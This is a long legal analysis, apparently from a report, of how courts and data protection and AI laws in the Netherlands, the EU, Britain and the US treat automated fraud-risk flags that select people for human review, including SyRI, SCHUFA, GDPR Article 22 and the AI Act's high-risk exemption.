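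Whether a flag affected the outcome depends on what would have happened without it. A reviewer who opened the same file for a better reason would have found the same error, so on that assumption the flag made no difference. But if nobody had opened the file, the claimant would have kept the money. Courts tend to assume the better reason. This is fair to some extent, since the claimant was not entitled to the money and the public would pay for the agency's mistake if she kept it. However, it leaves an agency with little to fear from selecting people unlawfully, provided it finds an error.

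A Dutch case shows that a flag and the final decision can concern different things. A woman on social assistance told her municipality, Wijdemeren, that her mother gave her about €50 of groceries a week. The municipality decided that she should have reported this and demanded €7,000 back, and the case became a national scandal. According to *Rechtsbescherming tegen bestuurlijke gegevensverwerkingen* (Çapkurt, 2024), a Leiden thesis on legal protection against data processing by public bodies, the investigation began with a signal from the Inlichtingenbureau, a private foundation that compares government files to find discrepancies. The first court's judgment mentions the signal but not its content. It emerged only on appeal that the signal concerned a 2002 BMW registered in her name, although the court case was about groceries.

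The foundation produced more than 5.3 million such signals between 2017 and 2021. Çapkurt found over 240 published judgments from 2004 to 2023 that mention the foundation, most of which follow the same pattern of signal, investigation and demand for repayment. The claimants could in theory have contested the signal along with the decision, but Çapkurt found no example of anybody doing so. One reason may be that most of the signals were reports of plain facts, such as an undeclared bank account. Another is surely that a claimant's lawyer will concentrate on whether the claimant owes the money.

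The body that raises the flag may not be a party to the court case. *Vermogensonderzoek Turkije* (Schuurmans, 2019) discusses a case in which the Dutch pension agency investigated a man's property in Turkey and passed its findings to his municipality. He challenged how the agency had obtained the evidence, but the court would not assess this because the agency was not a party.

Judges can also overlook the selection because the agency hides it. Çapkurt recounts that during the childcare benefits scandal, the Dutch tax authority instructed staff to remove information about fraud investigations from case files. The courts heard many appeals without learning that the authority used risk profiles. The chair of the data protection authority later accused the country's highest administrative court of complicity in discrimination for failing to notice. That accusation seems harsh, given the information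 the judges had.

These obstacles face people who lose at the review. People the reviewer clears have nothing to appeal, and people the model does not flag seldom learn that it scored them. Çapkurt points out that under Dutch law, scoring someone who already receives a benefit produces no decision if no action follows, so the recipient has nothing to challenge in an administrative court. According to Çapkurt, a recipient who knows about the scoring can still demand information about it.

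### When neither step is open to challenge

In some cases, a person can contest neither the flag nor the final decision. American visa decisions are the clearest example. Under a doctrine called consular nonreviewability, courts will not review a consular officer's refusal of a visa to somebody abroad. A narrow exception applies when the refusal burdens the constitutional rights of an American citizen, but even then the government need only give a reason that looks legitimate and honest on its face. In *Department of State v. Muñoz* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a citizen whose Salvadoran husband had been refused a visa could not use the exception, because she had no constitutional right to have him admitted. The government did not tell the couple that it suspected him of belonging to a gang until after they sued. If software marks an application for extra security checks and the officer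 then refuses it, the applicant cannot challenge either step in court.

When staff at an American bank look into a software alert and find the transaction suspicious, they file a suspicious activity report with the Treasury, which received about 4.6 million such reports in fiscal year 2023. Federal law forbids the bank to tell the customer about the report and protects it from being sued for filing one. Britain makes it a crime to tip the customer off. The bank may also close the account, often without giving a reason. The secrecy is meant to stop money launderers from moving their money when they are reported, but it also prevents an innocent customer from correcting a mistake. If the state prosecutes her, she can contest the charge and the transaction records behind it, but the report itself stays confidential.

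In most European benefit, tax and immigration systems, a court can review the final decision, and a few courts have also examined how the agency selected the case.

### Courts that did examine selection

SyRI was a system that let Dutch public bodies combine their files to look for fraud in benefits, taxes and employment. It could draw on 17 categories of data, so broad that the judges found it hard to imagine any personal data they did not cover. A risk model gave people points for each warning sign, with more points for rarer signs, and marked those who scored above a cut-off as potential hits. Analysts checked these hits before the government issued a risk report naming somebody as worth investigating.

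Civil society groups, two writers and a trade union federation sued the Dutch state over the law that authorised SyRI. The Hague District Court found that the law violated the right to respect for private life (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, 2020).

The state argued, as agencies usually do, that a risk report was not a decision, because an official still had to investigate and the report could not be the sole basis for enforcement. The judges agreed that SyRI was not aimed at producing legal effects, but held that a risk report had a significant effect on the person's private life. The authorities could keep it for two years and pass it to the police or prosecutors on request, and nobody had to tell the person. Given that finding, the judges did not need to decide whether a risk report was an automated decision under data protection law.

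The state lost the case because it kept the model secret. It described the model as a simple decision tree but refused to disclose the warning signs, arguing that people would adjust their behaviour. The Hague District Court said it therefore could not check the description. It also could not tell whether SyRI discriminated, which was a real risk because the state had used the system only in what it called problem districts. The analysts' check for false positives did not solve this problem, because the way they made the final selection was also secret.

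The government did not appeal, according to Privacy First, one of the claimants. The ruling is well known but narrow. The judges accepted that fighting fraud justified some intrusion and that agencies may use risk profiles. They struck down one law because it lacked safeguards. The ruling did not give individuals a general right to contest a flag. The claimants could obtain it only because Dutch procedure allows interest groups to sue over legislation without waiting for a final decision against anyone.

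Later that year a Dutch court did examine the flag in an individual case. In one of the five projects listed in the SyRI judgment, Eindhoven had used a matrix of risk indicators to list *verwonderadressen*, roughly "addresses that make one wonder". Officials visited a household on the list and found travel stamps in the residents' passports. The municipality asked for details of their trips. When it did not get all of them, it withdrew their social assistance and demanded some of it back.

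The Central Appeals Tribunal, the highest Dutch court for social security, ruled on the case in December 2020 (ECLI:NL:CRVB:2020:3294). As Çapkurt explains, it accepted that municipalities may choose whom to investigate by risk profile, so long as they respect privacy, equality and the principles of good administration. But Eindhoven had not shown how it selected the addresses, so neither the residents nor the judges could check whether it had respected any of these. The investigation was therefore unlawful from the start. Everything that followed, from the home visit to the demand for travel details, resulted directly from it, so the municipality could not use what it had found. Eindhoven objected that it could have obtained the travel details some other way, but the tribunal rejected this argument because the municipality had not done so.

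Contrary to the usual approach, the tribunal did not ask what a reviewer would have found if she had opened the file for a better reason. But it has limited the principle. In a 2019 case about property in Turkey, officials made an unlawful home visit during an investigation that had begun lawfully, and the tribunal still allowed the land registry evidence.

The Dutch Supreme Court, which handles tax cases, is stricter with the taxpayer. In December 2021 it heard the appeal of a man whose deductions for alimony and medical costs the tax authority had cut after selecting his return in an anti-fraud project. Investigators later found that the project had filtered returns by criteria such as nationality and gifts to mosques. The man had raised the selection too late for the court to rule on it, but the judges set out general principles. How the authority handled a taxpayer's data does not normally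 affect whether it could lawfully check his return, and a breach of data protection rules alone does not reduce a tax bill that is otherwise correct. But if the authority selected the return using a criterion that violates a fundamental right, for example by discriminating on grounds of descent or religion, the court may have to exclude whatever the check found.

This compromise is sensible, but most taxpayers cannot use it. The authority must hand over the relevant data to a taxpayer who gives reasons for thinking the selection was unlawful. But Çapkurt objects that tax assessments do not normally mention risk profiling, so most people have no reason to suspect it. The claimants in Eindhoven could challenge their selection because the municipality had told them about the project.

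British claimants have another route, because equality law covers everything a public body does in carrying out its functions, not only its final decisions. The most useful precedent, which predates AI triage, concerns British immigration officers stationed at Prague Airport. In 2001 they questioned Roma travellers longer and more suspiciously than others, to stop them from reaching Britain to claim asylum. The House of Lords, then the highest court, held in 2004 that the extra scrutiny was itself unlawful discrimination, whatever the officer then decided. The officers had to treat each traveller as an individual, even though Roma were more likely to seek asylum.

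The 2020 challenge to the Home Office's visa-sorting tool relied on similar grounds, but the department withdrew the tool before a judge could rule. It maintained that the tool complied with equality law. Palmiotto notes that the full details of the algorithm remain unknown.

The Home Office also uses a triage tool to look for sham marriages. When a couple that includes certain foreign nationals gives notice of a wedding, the tool either passes them or refers their case to staff, who may open an investigation and extend the waiting period from 28 days to 70. The department's own assessment showed that couples with a Bulgarian, Greek, Romanian or Albanian partner failed the automated check unusually often. The Public Law Project began a challenge in 2023, arguing that the tool discriminated by nationality. The Home Office has resisted disclosing the criteria. As with visas, the dispute has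 consisted mostly of legal letters and requests for information and has not produced a precedent on triage.

The closest example of a court reviewing a flag comes from policing. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal considered South Wales Police's use of cameras that scanned crowds and alerted an officer when a face seemed to match a watchlist. The force pointed out that an officer always checked the match before anyone intervened. The judges held that the force had still breached its equality duty, because it had never properly tried to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. They noted that people also make mistakes in recognising faces. Edward Bridges, who brought the case, was not on a watchlist, and there was no final decision against him.

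### What litigants manage to contest

American benefit claimants have gone to court over algorithms many times, but usually without challenging how cases were selected. In *How Do Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems Used in Public Benefits Determinations Fail?*, Gules-Guctas analysed 71 federal and state court dockets in disability, unemployment and food assistance programmes. The study traces wrong results to the step at which an agency turns legal rules into code, where bad data, poor design choices or the system's limits can distort those rules. Gules-Guctas concludes that such errors are a systemic governance problem that agencies cannot solve by fixing each one after it appears.

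The claimants in those cases were contesting determinations. *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations* (Center for Democracy & Technology, 2020) covers the disability cases that lawyers cite most often, in which a formula set how much care or money a person received. Arkansas used one to allocate hours of home care, and its courts blocked the formula because the state had not given the public proper notice before adopting it. A federal court in Idaho found that a formula for care budgets was so unreliable, and the state's explanations so poor, that it violated due process. A cut in care is clearly a final decision, and once claimants had challenged it in court, their lawyers could examine the software behind it.

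Fraud detection has reached the courts in a similar way. Gilman (2026) writes in *Code and Consequences* that fraud algorithms have wrongly accused thousands of people around the world and remain largely unaccountable to them. In Michigan, an unemployment system introduced in 2013 compared records, sent questionnaires and issued findings of fraud, often with no human involvement. The state seized wages and tax refunds. The people wrongly accused eventually won compensation, but they had sued over the accusations and the money. If the software had only referred them to an investigator who cleared them, they would have had little to sue over.

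For the same reason, the 71 dockets cannot show how often flags are wrong. They contain only disputes that reached court, and a false flag that ends in clearance rarely gets there.

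## Whether selection for review counts as an automated decision in data protection law

A claimant whom the reviewer clears has no final decision to appeal, but she may have rights over how the agency used her data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), officially *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), restricts important decisions made solely by software. If a flag counts as such a decision, the agency needs specific permission to make it and must protect the person flagged, whatever the reviewer later finds.

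Article 22 gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, is authorised by a law that contains suitable safeguards, or is based on the person's explicit consent. Despite the word "right", the EU's Court of Justice reads Article 22 as a prohibition, so an agency must comply even if nobody objects.

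A flag that falls outside Article 22 must still meet the GDPR's general rules. As Hildebrandt points out in Jotwell, the agency needs a legal basis for using the data and has to be open about how it uses them. But the person doesn't get Article 22's extra safeguards, which include human intervention, some form of explanation and a tighter ban on using sensitive data such as health or ethnic origin.

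### A decision, taken solely by software, with a significant effect

Article 22 covers a flag only if the flag is a decision, software alone produced it, and it has a legal or similarly significant effect.

Most flags easily count as decisions under the GDPR, where the word is much broader than in the case law on preparatory acts. In *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024), a letter of advice to the government, the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) interprets "decision" to cover any choice by a system that has consequences for an individual. The authority argues that under a narrower reading, computers could cause serious harm without taking a "decision", and Article 22 would not apply.

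Whether software alone made the decision depends on whether one means the refusal or the flag. If a reviewer reads the file and refuses the advance, the refusal is a human decision, provided she did more than sign off on the computer's output. But the system flagged the claim before anyone reviewed it. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens reasons that human involvement comes between an automated decision and its consequences, not between the application and the decision. On that view, the flag is a fully automated decision, and the reviewer's job is to prevent it from having unwarranted consequences.

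Most flags do not affect people enough to count as automated decisions. A referral for review does not change the person's legal rights, so the flag has to affect her significantly in some other way. European guidelines describe such effects as ones that could seriously alter somebody's circumstances or choices, last a long time, or lead to exclusion or discrimination. In two cases brought by drivers for the ride-hailing companies Ola and Uber, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found in 2023 that some automated decisions met this standard because they influenced how much work a driver got, or amounted to serious accusations that could lead to a driver losing his taxi licence. The court also gave weight to the repetition of the decisions.

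The same act can affect two people very differently. The British data protection regulator, the ICO, gives the example in *Does article 22 apply to our use of profiling tools?* of a ban from an online service, which may be trivial for one user but cause another a financial loss. Similarly, a one-day delay to a benefit advance matters far more to a claimant with no food in the house than to one with savings.

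### Five complications

Binns and Veale worked through these difficulties in *Is That Your Final Decision?* (2021), which concerns decisions that take several stages, some manual and some automated. They found five complications. (The examples are not theirs.)

1. A process may have enough human input in general but none for some of the people in it. Suppose staff read every flagged claim except those with a score above 95%, which the system refuses by itself. The agency can truthfully say that people decide most flagged cases, but that does not help the claimants at the top of the list.
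2. It may be unclear where the decision is. Software puts a visa application in the slow queue, a junior officer drafts a refusal and a senior officer signs it. Any of the three could be "the decision", and only the queueing was automatic.
3. The effect could mean what a decision might do to anybody or what it did to this person. Of two flagged claimants, one waits a day for her money and the other misses her rent. If only actual effects count, an agency can't know in advance whether Article 22 applies to its system.
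4. An early automated step can rule out an outcome before any person is involved. If software discards 900 of 1,000 job applications, a manager can choose with great care among the other 100 and still never hire anyone from the 900.
5. Attention to the last step can distract from the earlier ones. A regulator who reads an agency's refusal letters may find every one of them sound and never ask how the agency came to open those files.

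Fraud checks differ from the job example because people the software doesn't flag get what they asked for, while those it flags face a reviewer. Unflagged people therefore rarely have reason to complain. This makes triage for fraud checks less harmful than triage for jobs, but it also means the harm is the review itself, which is harder to measure than a lost job.

Binns and Veale doubted that courts or regulators could interpret the law clearly, fairly and consistently for many realistic systems. Two years later, the Court of Justice had to determine which stage of one such system counted as the decision.

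### SCHUFA

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks and other businesses. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined the method, but refused to disclose which factors it used and how it weighted them. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. She complained to the data protection authority of the state of Hesse and, when it took no action against SCHUFA, went to court.

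In December 2023, the Court of Justice held (C-634/21) that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that a bank would almost always refuse a consumer loan if the score was too low.

The Court was concerned about a gap in protection. If the score were only a preparatory act, SCHUFA would not be taking a decision, so Article 22 would not bind it. The bank would be taking the decision, but it might escape Article 22 too because an employee was involved. The bank also could not explain the score, because SCHUFA had not told it how the calculation worked. Each company could refer the woman to the other. The Court closed this gap by treating the score as the decision.

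Such a ruling can entitle a person to a useful explanation. In February 2025 the same court considered a case in which a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract because of an automated credit check (C-203/22). It held that she was entitled to a clear account of the procedure and principles that the credit agency had actually applied to her data, and that a complicated formula was not enough. If the agency wanted to protect trade secrets, it had to show them to the authority or court, which would decide how much she could see.

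### Whether SCHUFA reaches a flag that only triggers scrutiny

On a narrow reading, the ruling hardly applies to flags. A low credit score nearly always led to a refused loan, whereas a flag only leads to a review by a person. In the invented example of 100,000 claims, reviewers clear 70% of the people the model flags. A bank that lent to 70% of applicants with low scores would hardly be drawing strongly on the score. The reviewer also bases a refusal on what she finds in the file, which may be unrelated to why the model flagged it.

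The broad reading looks at the agency's choice of whose request to examine, which comes before any refusal of an advance. The agency uses the score every time it makes that choice, and no official looks through the unflagged requests for ones that seem odd. The score therefore determines who gets a review at least as firmly as SCHUFA's score determined who got a loan, and Article 22 applies if being reviewed is a significant effect.

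The broad reading fits the Court's reasoning better, because it doesn't let an agency avoid Article 22 by calling the automated step preparatory. But the gap in legal protection that worried the judges is smaller when one agency both scores and decides, since it can't claim not to know how its own model works. It remains as wide when the flag comes from another body, as with the risk profiles in the EU's travel authorisation system or the signals that Dutch municipalities receive from the Inlichtingenbureau.

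Reviewers may often agree with the model because its flags are good or because their reviews are careless. The SCHUFA test does not distinguish between these explanations, because it depends only on how strongly the outcome follows the score.

Few rulings apply SCHUFA to public bodies. An early one concerned a system that Austria's public employment service had developed to sort jobseekers by their predicted chance of finding work, with counsellors making the final assignment. The data protection authority had prohibited the system, and a lower court had lifted the prohibition. Two weeks after SCHUFA, the Supreme Administrative Court set aside the lower court's ruling. It held that whether Article 22 applied depended on how far the score determined the counsellors' assignments. The ruling applies SCHUFA beyond private contracts, but the score in this case affected what help a person received.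 The Court of Justice does not appear to have ruled on a public body's flag that leads only to a check.

### The Dutch authority's advice on tax returns

The fullest official answer comes from the Netherlands, where the question has large practical consequences. Under the exception for decisions authorised by law, Dutch law lets public bodies automate decisions such as awarding child benefit, but not decisions based on profiling. So if flagging a tax return counts as a significant decision based on profiling, the tax authority needs a specific law that authorises it.

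In 2024 the finance ministry consulted the state advocate, the law firm that represents the Dutch government. According to *Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties* (Drouen, Ridderbos-Hovingh and colleagues, 2025), the firm replied in March that the courts had not yet settled the open terms in Article 22. It thought automated selection by risk could probably count as automated decision-making. The government then consulted the data protection authority, whose advice of 10 October 2024 was more accommodating.

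Software applies selection rules to every Dutch income tax return. One rule might flag people who have just bought their first home, because they often make mistakes. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, had no doubt that this was profiling, since the rule applies a general assumption to an individual before anyone knows whether it is true of that person. A rule that uses an amount of money as a threshold because a different tax rate applies above it would not be profiling, because it involves no prediction. The authority also said that profiling affects everyone a system assesses, not only the people it flags. If a system marks 1% of applications as risky, it has also profiled the other 99% by giving them a low-risk profile.

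So deciding whether to flag a return is a decision based on profiling. The authority then considered the possible consequences of that decision.

An unflagged return leads to an automatic tax assessment. Article 22 applies because the assessment has legal effects and no person takes part in it. But the amount follows from the figures the taxpayer declared and other facts the tax authority already holds, not from the profiling, so the general Dutch exception covers the assessment. A flagged return goes to an official, who checks whether the assumption behind the flag is true of this taxpayer. The resulting assessment is a human decision and falls outside Article 22, unless the official does not know how the selection rule works.

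The flag may also have effects of its own, apart from the assessment. The authority distinguished between ordinary burdens and more serious ones.

| Not normally significant | May be significant |
|---|---|
| Supplying more information, with the time and effort it takes | An unannounced home visit that follows automatically from the flag |
| A foreseeable check, and a later assessment because of it | Full checks year after year because of one earlier flag |
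| A higher chance that a real mistake comes to light | A lasting and much higher chance of corrections and investigations for certain people or groups |
| An audit of all of a business's books | Storing the flag or sharing it with other bodies that may act on it |

This division of the cases is sensible, though the left-hand column favours the agency. A full audit can be an ordeal for somebody who works alone. The authority was also writing about tax returns, where a late assessment seldom leaves anyone without income. It did not say that delaying a subsistence benefit would be equally harmless, and it stressed that what counts as significant varies from case to case.

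The right-hand column is more useful to claimants than it first appears, because repeated checks can have more than a trivial effect even when a single check does not. If a model keeps flagging the same person because her circumstances stay the same, Article 22 may apply to the pattern even though it would not apply to any one review. She would have to show that the model caused the repetition, and agencies rarely publish the records she would need.

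### Five conditions

Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens concluded that agencies may select cases by risk without a specific law, but only under five conditions.

- The agency has investigated the risk of discrimination beforehand and dealt with it. It must base its selection rules on relevant, validated statistical research.
- It checks regularly whether the rules discriminate in practice, because criteria that look neutral can still pick out one group far too often.
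- The flag has consequences for the person only after meaningful human involvement.
- The flag does not automatically have other significant effects, for example because the agency stores it or passes it on for other uses.
- The person can find out about the selection. The agency must normally tell her the reason for it, at the latest when it announces the final decision.

Two of these are stricter than they seem. In explaining the regular checks, the authority said that an agency cannot use a selection rule whose criteria nobody can properly test, such as the weights in a neural network, because a person who suspected discrimination could not prove it. Taken literally, this bars public agencies from using many modern models to detect fraud, however accurate the models are. The authority also accepted that an agency fighting fraud may have to tell people about their selection only in abstract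 terms, but it held that a general clause in Dutch law allowing agencies to restrict people's rights was invalid for this purpose. Parliament would have to pass a more specific law, and as far as the authority knew, it had not done so.

As part of this protection, the authority also wanted the system to flag signs that a taxpayer had made a mistake to her own disadvantage.

### Objections to the advice

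The government adopted the advice in December 2024, which meant that agencies could go on selecting cases without new legislation. But the advice does not bind the courts, and the authority itself noted that it could not definitively interpret an EU concept.

Drouen and colleagues summarise a 2025 critique of the authority's five conditions by Çapkurt, whose thesis traced how Dutch courts deal with signals and risk profiles. One objection is that several of the conditions are proper GDPR safeguards but do not affect whether Article 22 applies. Testing for discrimination, for instance, does not make a decision any less automated. The authority replied that it had never meant to write only about Article 22. That is a fair answer, but it leaves agencies with a list in which only some conditions determine whether the prohibition applies.

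Çapkurt also objects to how the authority judges human involvement. Its advice focuses on whether the official understands the selection process, whereas the Court of Justice in SCHUFA looked at how strongly the score influenced what people did. DWP's practice of hiding the flag from its reviewers therefore counts in the department's favour under SCHUFA but against it under the Dutch advice, because an official who does not know about the flag cannot judge whether the selection was justified. Each approach protects against a real danger, since a reviewer who does not know about the flag will judge the file with an open mind but will not notice when the model repeatedly selects the wrong people.

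In the third objection, Çapkurt doubts the authority's argument that a check does not significantly affect people because anyone who files a return can expect one. If officials look further into the facts only because an algorithm selected someone, the selection may well be an automated decision. Çapkurt adds that the Dutch constitution requires an act of parliament for interference with private life, and calls fundamental rights a blind spot in the advice. The authority denies having overlooked them.

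Three other Dutch scholars, Zwenne, Van der Voorn and Zamani, think the authority was inconsistent. It read "decision" broadly and accepted that a flag could be one, but then treated the review of a tax return as outside Article 22 because a person took part. They find some merit in both lines of reasoning, but conclude that the case law best supports treating the flag as a decision in its own right, which Article 22 prohibits in principle if it significantly affects the person. This is close to the broad reading of SCHUFA, and it seems the better view. The choice between the two readings makes no difference for an ordinary check, which would fall outside Article 22 either way because it would not significantly affect the person.

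### What Dutch agencies do in practice

After adopting the advice, the government wanted to know whether agencies met the conditions. The interior ministry and a network of public service providers commissioned a study, which the research firm Pro Facto carried out with a legal consultancy. Drouen and colleagues sent a questionnaire to the network's 86 members and received 36 complete responses. They then asked the remaining members only whether they used automated tools to select cases by risk, and received 50 answers to that question in total. Of these organisations, 22% used such tools, 68% did not and 10% did not know. The researchers also held group interviews with 11 providers.

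Most of the tools were simple decision trees that helped direct scarce staff. Judging from the interviews, Article 22 did not appear to prohibit them, because a person examined each case before anything happened to anyone. But the researchers did not inspect any tools, and some of the organisations were still working out which ones they had.

The agencies did poorly on discrimination. The researchers could not establish whether the tools rested on validated statistical research, and the agencies generally had not explicitly considered discrimination when developing and managing them. All the agencies interviewed checked their tools periodically, but some checked only that the software was running properly. Most had no procedure to ensure that anyone looked for discriminatory results. A few said that testing for bias was legally awkward because it required sensitive personal data.

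One organisation did not want more than 50% of its selections to turn out correct, because it thought a higher figure would mean it was looking too narrowly at certain groups. This safeguard is mistaken, because a model's precision does not show whether it discriminates. A model can be right about 90% of the people it flags without discriminating, or be right about 20% and flag one ethnic group for no good reason. Capping precision only increases the share of flagged people who have done nothing wrong. Other agencies used a better safeguard and mixed randomly chosen people into the list, so that staff would not come to think that everybody breaks the rules.

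The agencies' decisions also did not mention that software had selected the case, although the authority had asked them to. Some agencies pointed to a general privacy statement or to the public register of algorithms, which several considered of little use to citizens. One interviewee said that staff never saw the scores and could not have told a client how the system arrived at them.

Many organisations were certain that selection did not influence the final decision, citing the number of steps in between. Drouen and colleagues heard no evidence for this claim. They asked whether an inspector who knows that a case came from a risk list might examine it more strictly, and they recommended research on the question.

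The study is better evidence of what agencies believe than of what their tools do. The response rate was 42% on most questions, and the researchers call the survey results only indicative. The interviewees worked on the tools and approved the notes of their own interviews, and staff of several agencies sat on the committee that guided the study. Municipalities are missing because only one answered the call to take part. This is a serious gap because municipalities run social assistance, and the best-known Dutch disputes over selection, including the one in Eindhoven, arose there. If anything, these weaknesses make the findings on discrimination more worrying, because agencies had good reason to present themselves well.

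### The British test of meaningful human involvement

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the *Data protection and privacy* part of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since replaced Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling led to the decision.

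The Act also lifts most of the restrictions on significant decisions made by software alone. Organisations may now make such decisions if they tell the person, let her make representations, give her access to a human and let her contest the result. The old restrictions remain mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health.

The new wording does not define "decision", so it leaves open whether a flag is one. British courts may take SCHUFA into account but need not follow it, because the Court of Justice decided it after Britain left the EU. A flagged claimant could use the reference to profiling to argue that DWP reached its refusal partly by profiling, because nobody would have opened her file without the model. DWP would answer that an employee weighed the evidence, and it would probably win on the wording of the Act.

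Claimants whom the model does not flag may have a stronger claim to the new safeguards than those it flags. DWP approves most of their advances automatically, and an approval has a legal effect even though it favours the claimant. On that basis they are entitled to all the safeguards, including the right to contest the decision. If the flag itself does not count as an automated decision, flagged claimants get none of them, because a human reviews their cases. The Dutch advice similarly applies Article 22 to the automatic assessment of an unflagged return but usually not to the check of a flagged one.

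Ministers could change this by regulation, with Parliament's approval. The Act lets them specify which kinds of case have meaningful human involvement and which kinds of decision have a significant effect, so they could bring flags under the safeguards or exclude them permanently.

Police and intelligence agencies have separate rules. For police work, the rules cover only decisions with adverse effects, and a force can withhold the safeguards to protect an investigation, provided that a person reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. For the intelligence services, a decision is exempt from the restrictions if the process gives a human being "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence it, even if nobody takes that opportunity.

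General data protection duties apply whether or not selection for review counts as an automated decision. The ICO's *What if Article 22 doesn't apply to our processing?* reminds organisations that they must still follow the data protection principles when a human is involved, and that they need a lawful basis for any new profiles they create. The ICO is reviewing this guidance because of the Act.

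### Proposals to change Article 22 in the EU

The EU may also rewrite Article 22. The European Commission proposed changes on 19 November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a bill to simplify EU rules on data and technology. The changes would replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of circumstances in which organisations may take them. They would also clarify that a company can rely on the exception for contracts even when a person could have taken the decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the proposal would abandon a prohibition with limited exceptions.

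EU governments, negotiating in the Council, also seem to have been wary. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an early compromise text appeared to drop the structural changes to Article 22. The Council settled its position on 21 October 2026 and will now negotiate with the European Parliament, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The 2016 wording stays in force until they agree on a text.

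The Commission's version would not resolve the dispute over flags, because it would change when an organisation may leave a significant decision to software, but not what counts as a decision or how serious an effect has to be.

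## How AI laws treat tools that only prepare a human decision

Disputes under Article 22 of the GDPR are about whether a flag is itself a decision. AI laws mostly avoid that question by listing sensitive uses of software, such as deciding who gets a benefit, and applying if the software influences the decision enough. Lawmakers have worded this threshold differently, with phrases including "materially influence", "principal basis" and "substantially replace", and the wording can determine whether a triage tool is subject to heavy duties or none.

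### The EU's list and its exemption

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, applies most of its duties only to high-risk systems. The systems relevant to triage appear in Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas, including employment, public benefits, law enforcement and migration. For benefits, the list covers AI that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential support, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim it.

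Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that does not materially influence the outcome of decisions. The provider, meaning the company that supplies the system or an agency that builds its own, can claim the exemption if the system does one of four things:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper review.
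- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

A system on the list that profiles people is always high-risk, even if its task is only preparatory, as flagging seems to be. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which covers automated evaluation of a person's reliability or behaviour, for example. A model that predicts from a claimant's data whether she is committing fraud clearly profiles her.

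The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026, define "preparatory" narrowly. A preparatory task comes before the assessment and has very little effect on it, such as indexing files or showing an official the relevant legal provisions. Software that evaluates the particular case or recommends an outcome does not qualify. A provider also cannot avoid high-risk status simply by adding a human to the process.

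One of the examples is close to DWP's advances model. A system checks benefit applications for irregularities or signs of fraud, and a case handler assesses whether each flagged claim is fraudulent. The European Commission classes this system as high-risk because the flag determines which applications face "further scrutiny, delay, suspension or potential refusal". Courts that decline to review preparatory acts treat these same consequences as too slight or too early to matter.

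The guidelines will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Comments on the draft closed on 23 July 2026, according to the European Commission's help page *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. A provider could cite the Act's preamble to dispute the fraud example, because the preamble describes material influence as an effect on the substance of a decision and thereby on its outcome. A flag that only opens a file arguably affects neither. The argument fails for most fraud models because they profile people. It is more likely to succeed for flags that involve no prediction, such as those from a tool that detects when two documents disagree, and a court might not follow the Commission in those cases.

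### A fraud score, a document sorter and a duplicate detector

Suppose a benefits agency in an EU country buys three tools. The first scores claimants for fraud risk and refers those with the highest scores to a reviewer. This tool is high-risk because it is on the list and profiles people.

The second tool sorts incoming documents into fixed folders, such as identity papers and tenancy agreements. This is a narrow procedural task, so the provider can claim the exemption. The provider would lose the exemption if the tool also labelled documents as more or less useful, ranked them or hid some from the official, because those are judgements about the evidence. A tool that only works out which office should handle an application is not on the list. That example would not cover a tool that allocates applications by risk, as the Home Office's visa tool did.

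The third tool finds duplicates. The Act's preamble lists duplicate detection as an example of a narrow procedural task, and the Commission's example is a tool that marks exact copies of attachments in a visa file. The answer probably changes if the tool looks for different claimants who share a bank account and reports them as possible fraudsters, because its output is then a fraud indicator about a person, even though the tool may still do little more than match numbers.

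An agency cannot avoid the rules by dividing one system into harmless-looking parts. If the duplicate detector feeds the fraud score, the European Commission would assess the two together, and the combined system is high-risk. Under the Commission's general principles, a supplier of general-purpose software also cannot avoid the rules with a clause that excludes high-risk uses if its sales materials promote those uses.

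Many flags fall outside the Act's high-risk rules altogether, though, for reasons unrelated to how much they influence anybody:

- Tax authorities that use AI for ordinary administrative checks are outside the law enforcement part of the list, and tax relief does not count as a benefit. The selection of Dutch tax returns, which the Dutch data protection authority considers profiling, would therefore not normally be high-risk.
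- A bank that looks for money laundering because the law obliges it to do so acts on its own behalf, not for the police. Its alerts are not high-risk under the law enforcement heading, and the entry on credit scoring excludes the detection of financial fraud.
- Software that only carries out rules written by people is generally not AI under the Act. A rule like HMRC's for flight records would probably escape, despite the harm it did.

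### Oversight, logs and explanations

Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and disregard or override it. The article also explicitly requires that they be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Separately, the agency using the system, called the deployer, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

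These duties suit a system that recommends an outcome better than one that selects cases. A reviewer can override a recommendation to refuse, but she cannot undo the selection of a file already in front of her. If the agency hides the flag from her, as DWP does, someone else must oversee the model. The requirement to be aware of automation bias is also modest, since a reviewer may know about the bias and still follow the flag.

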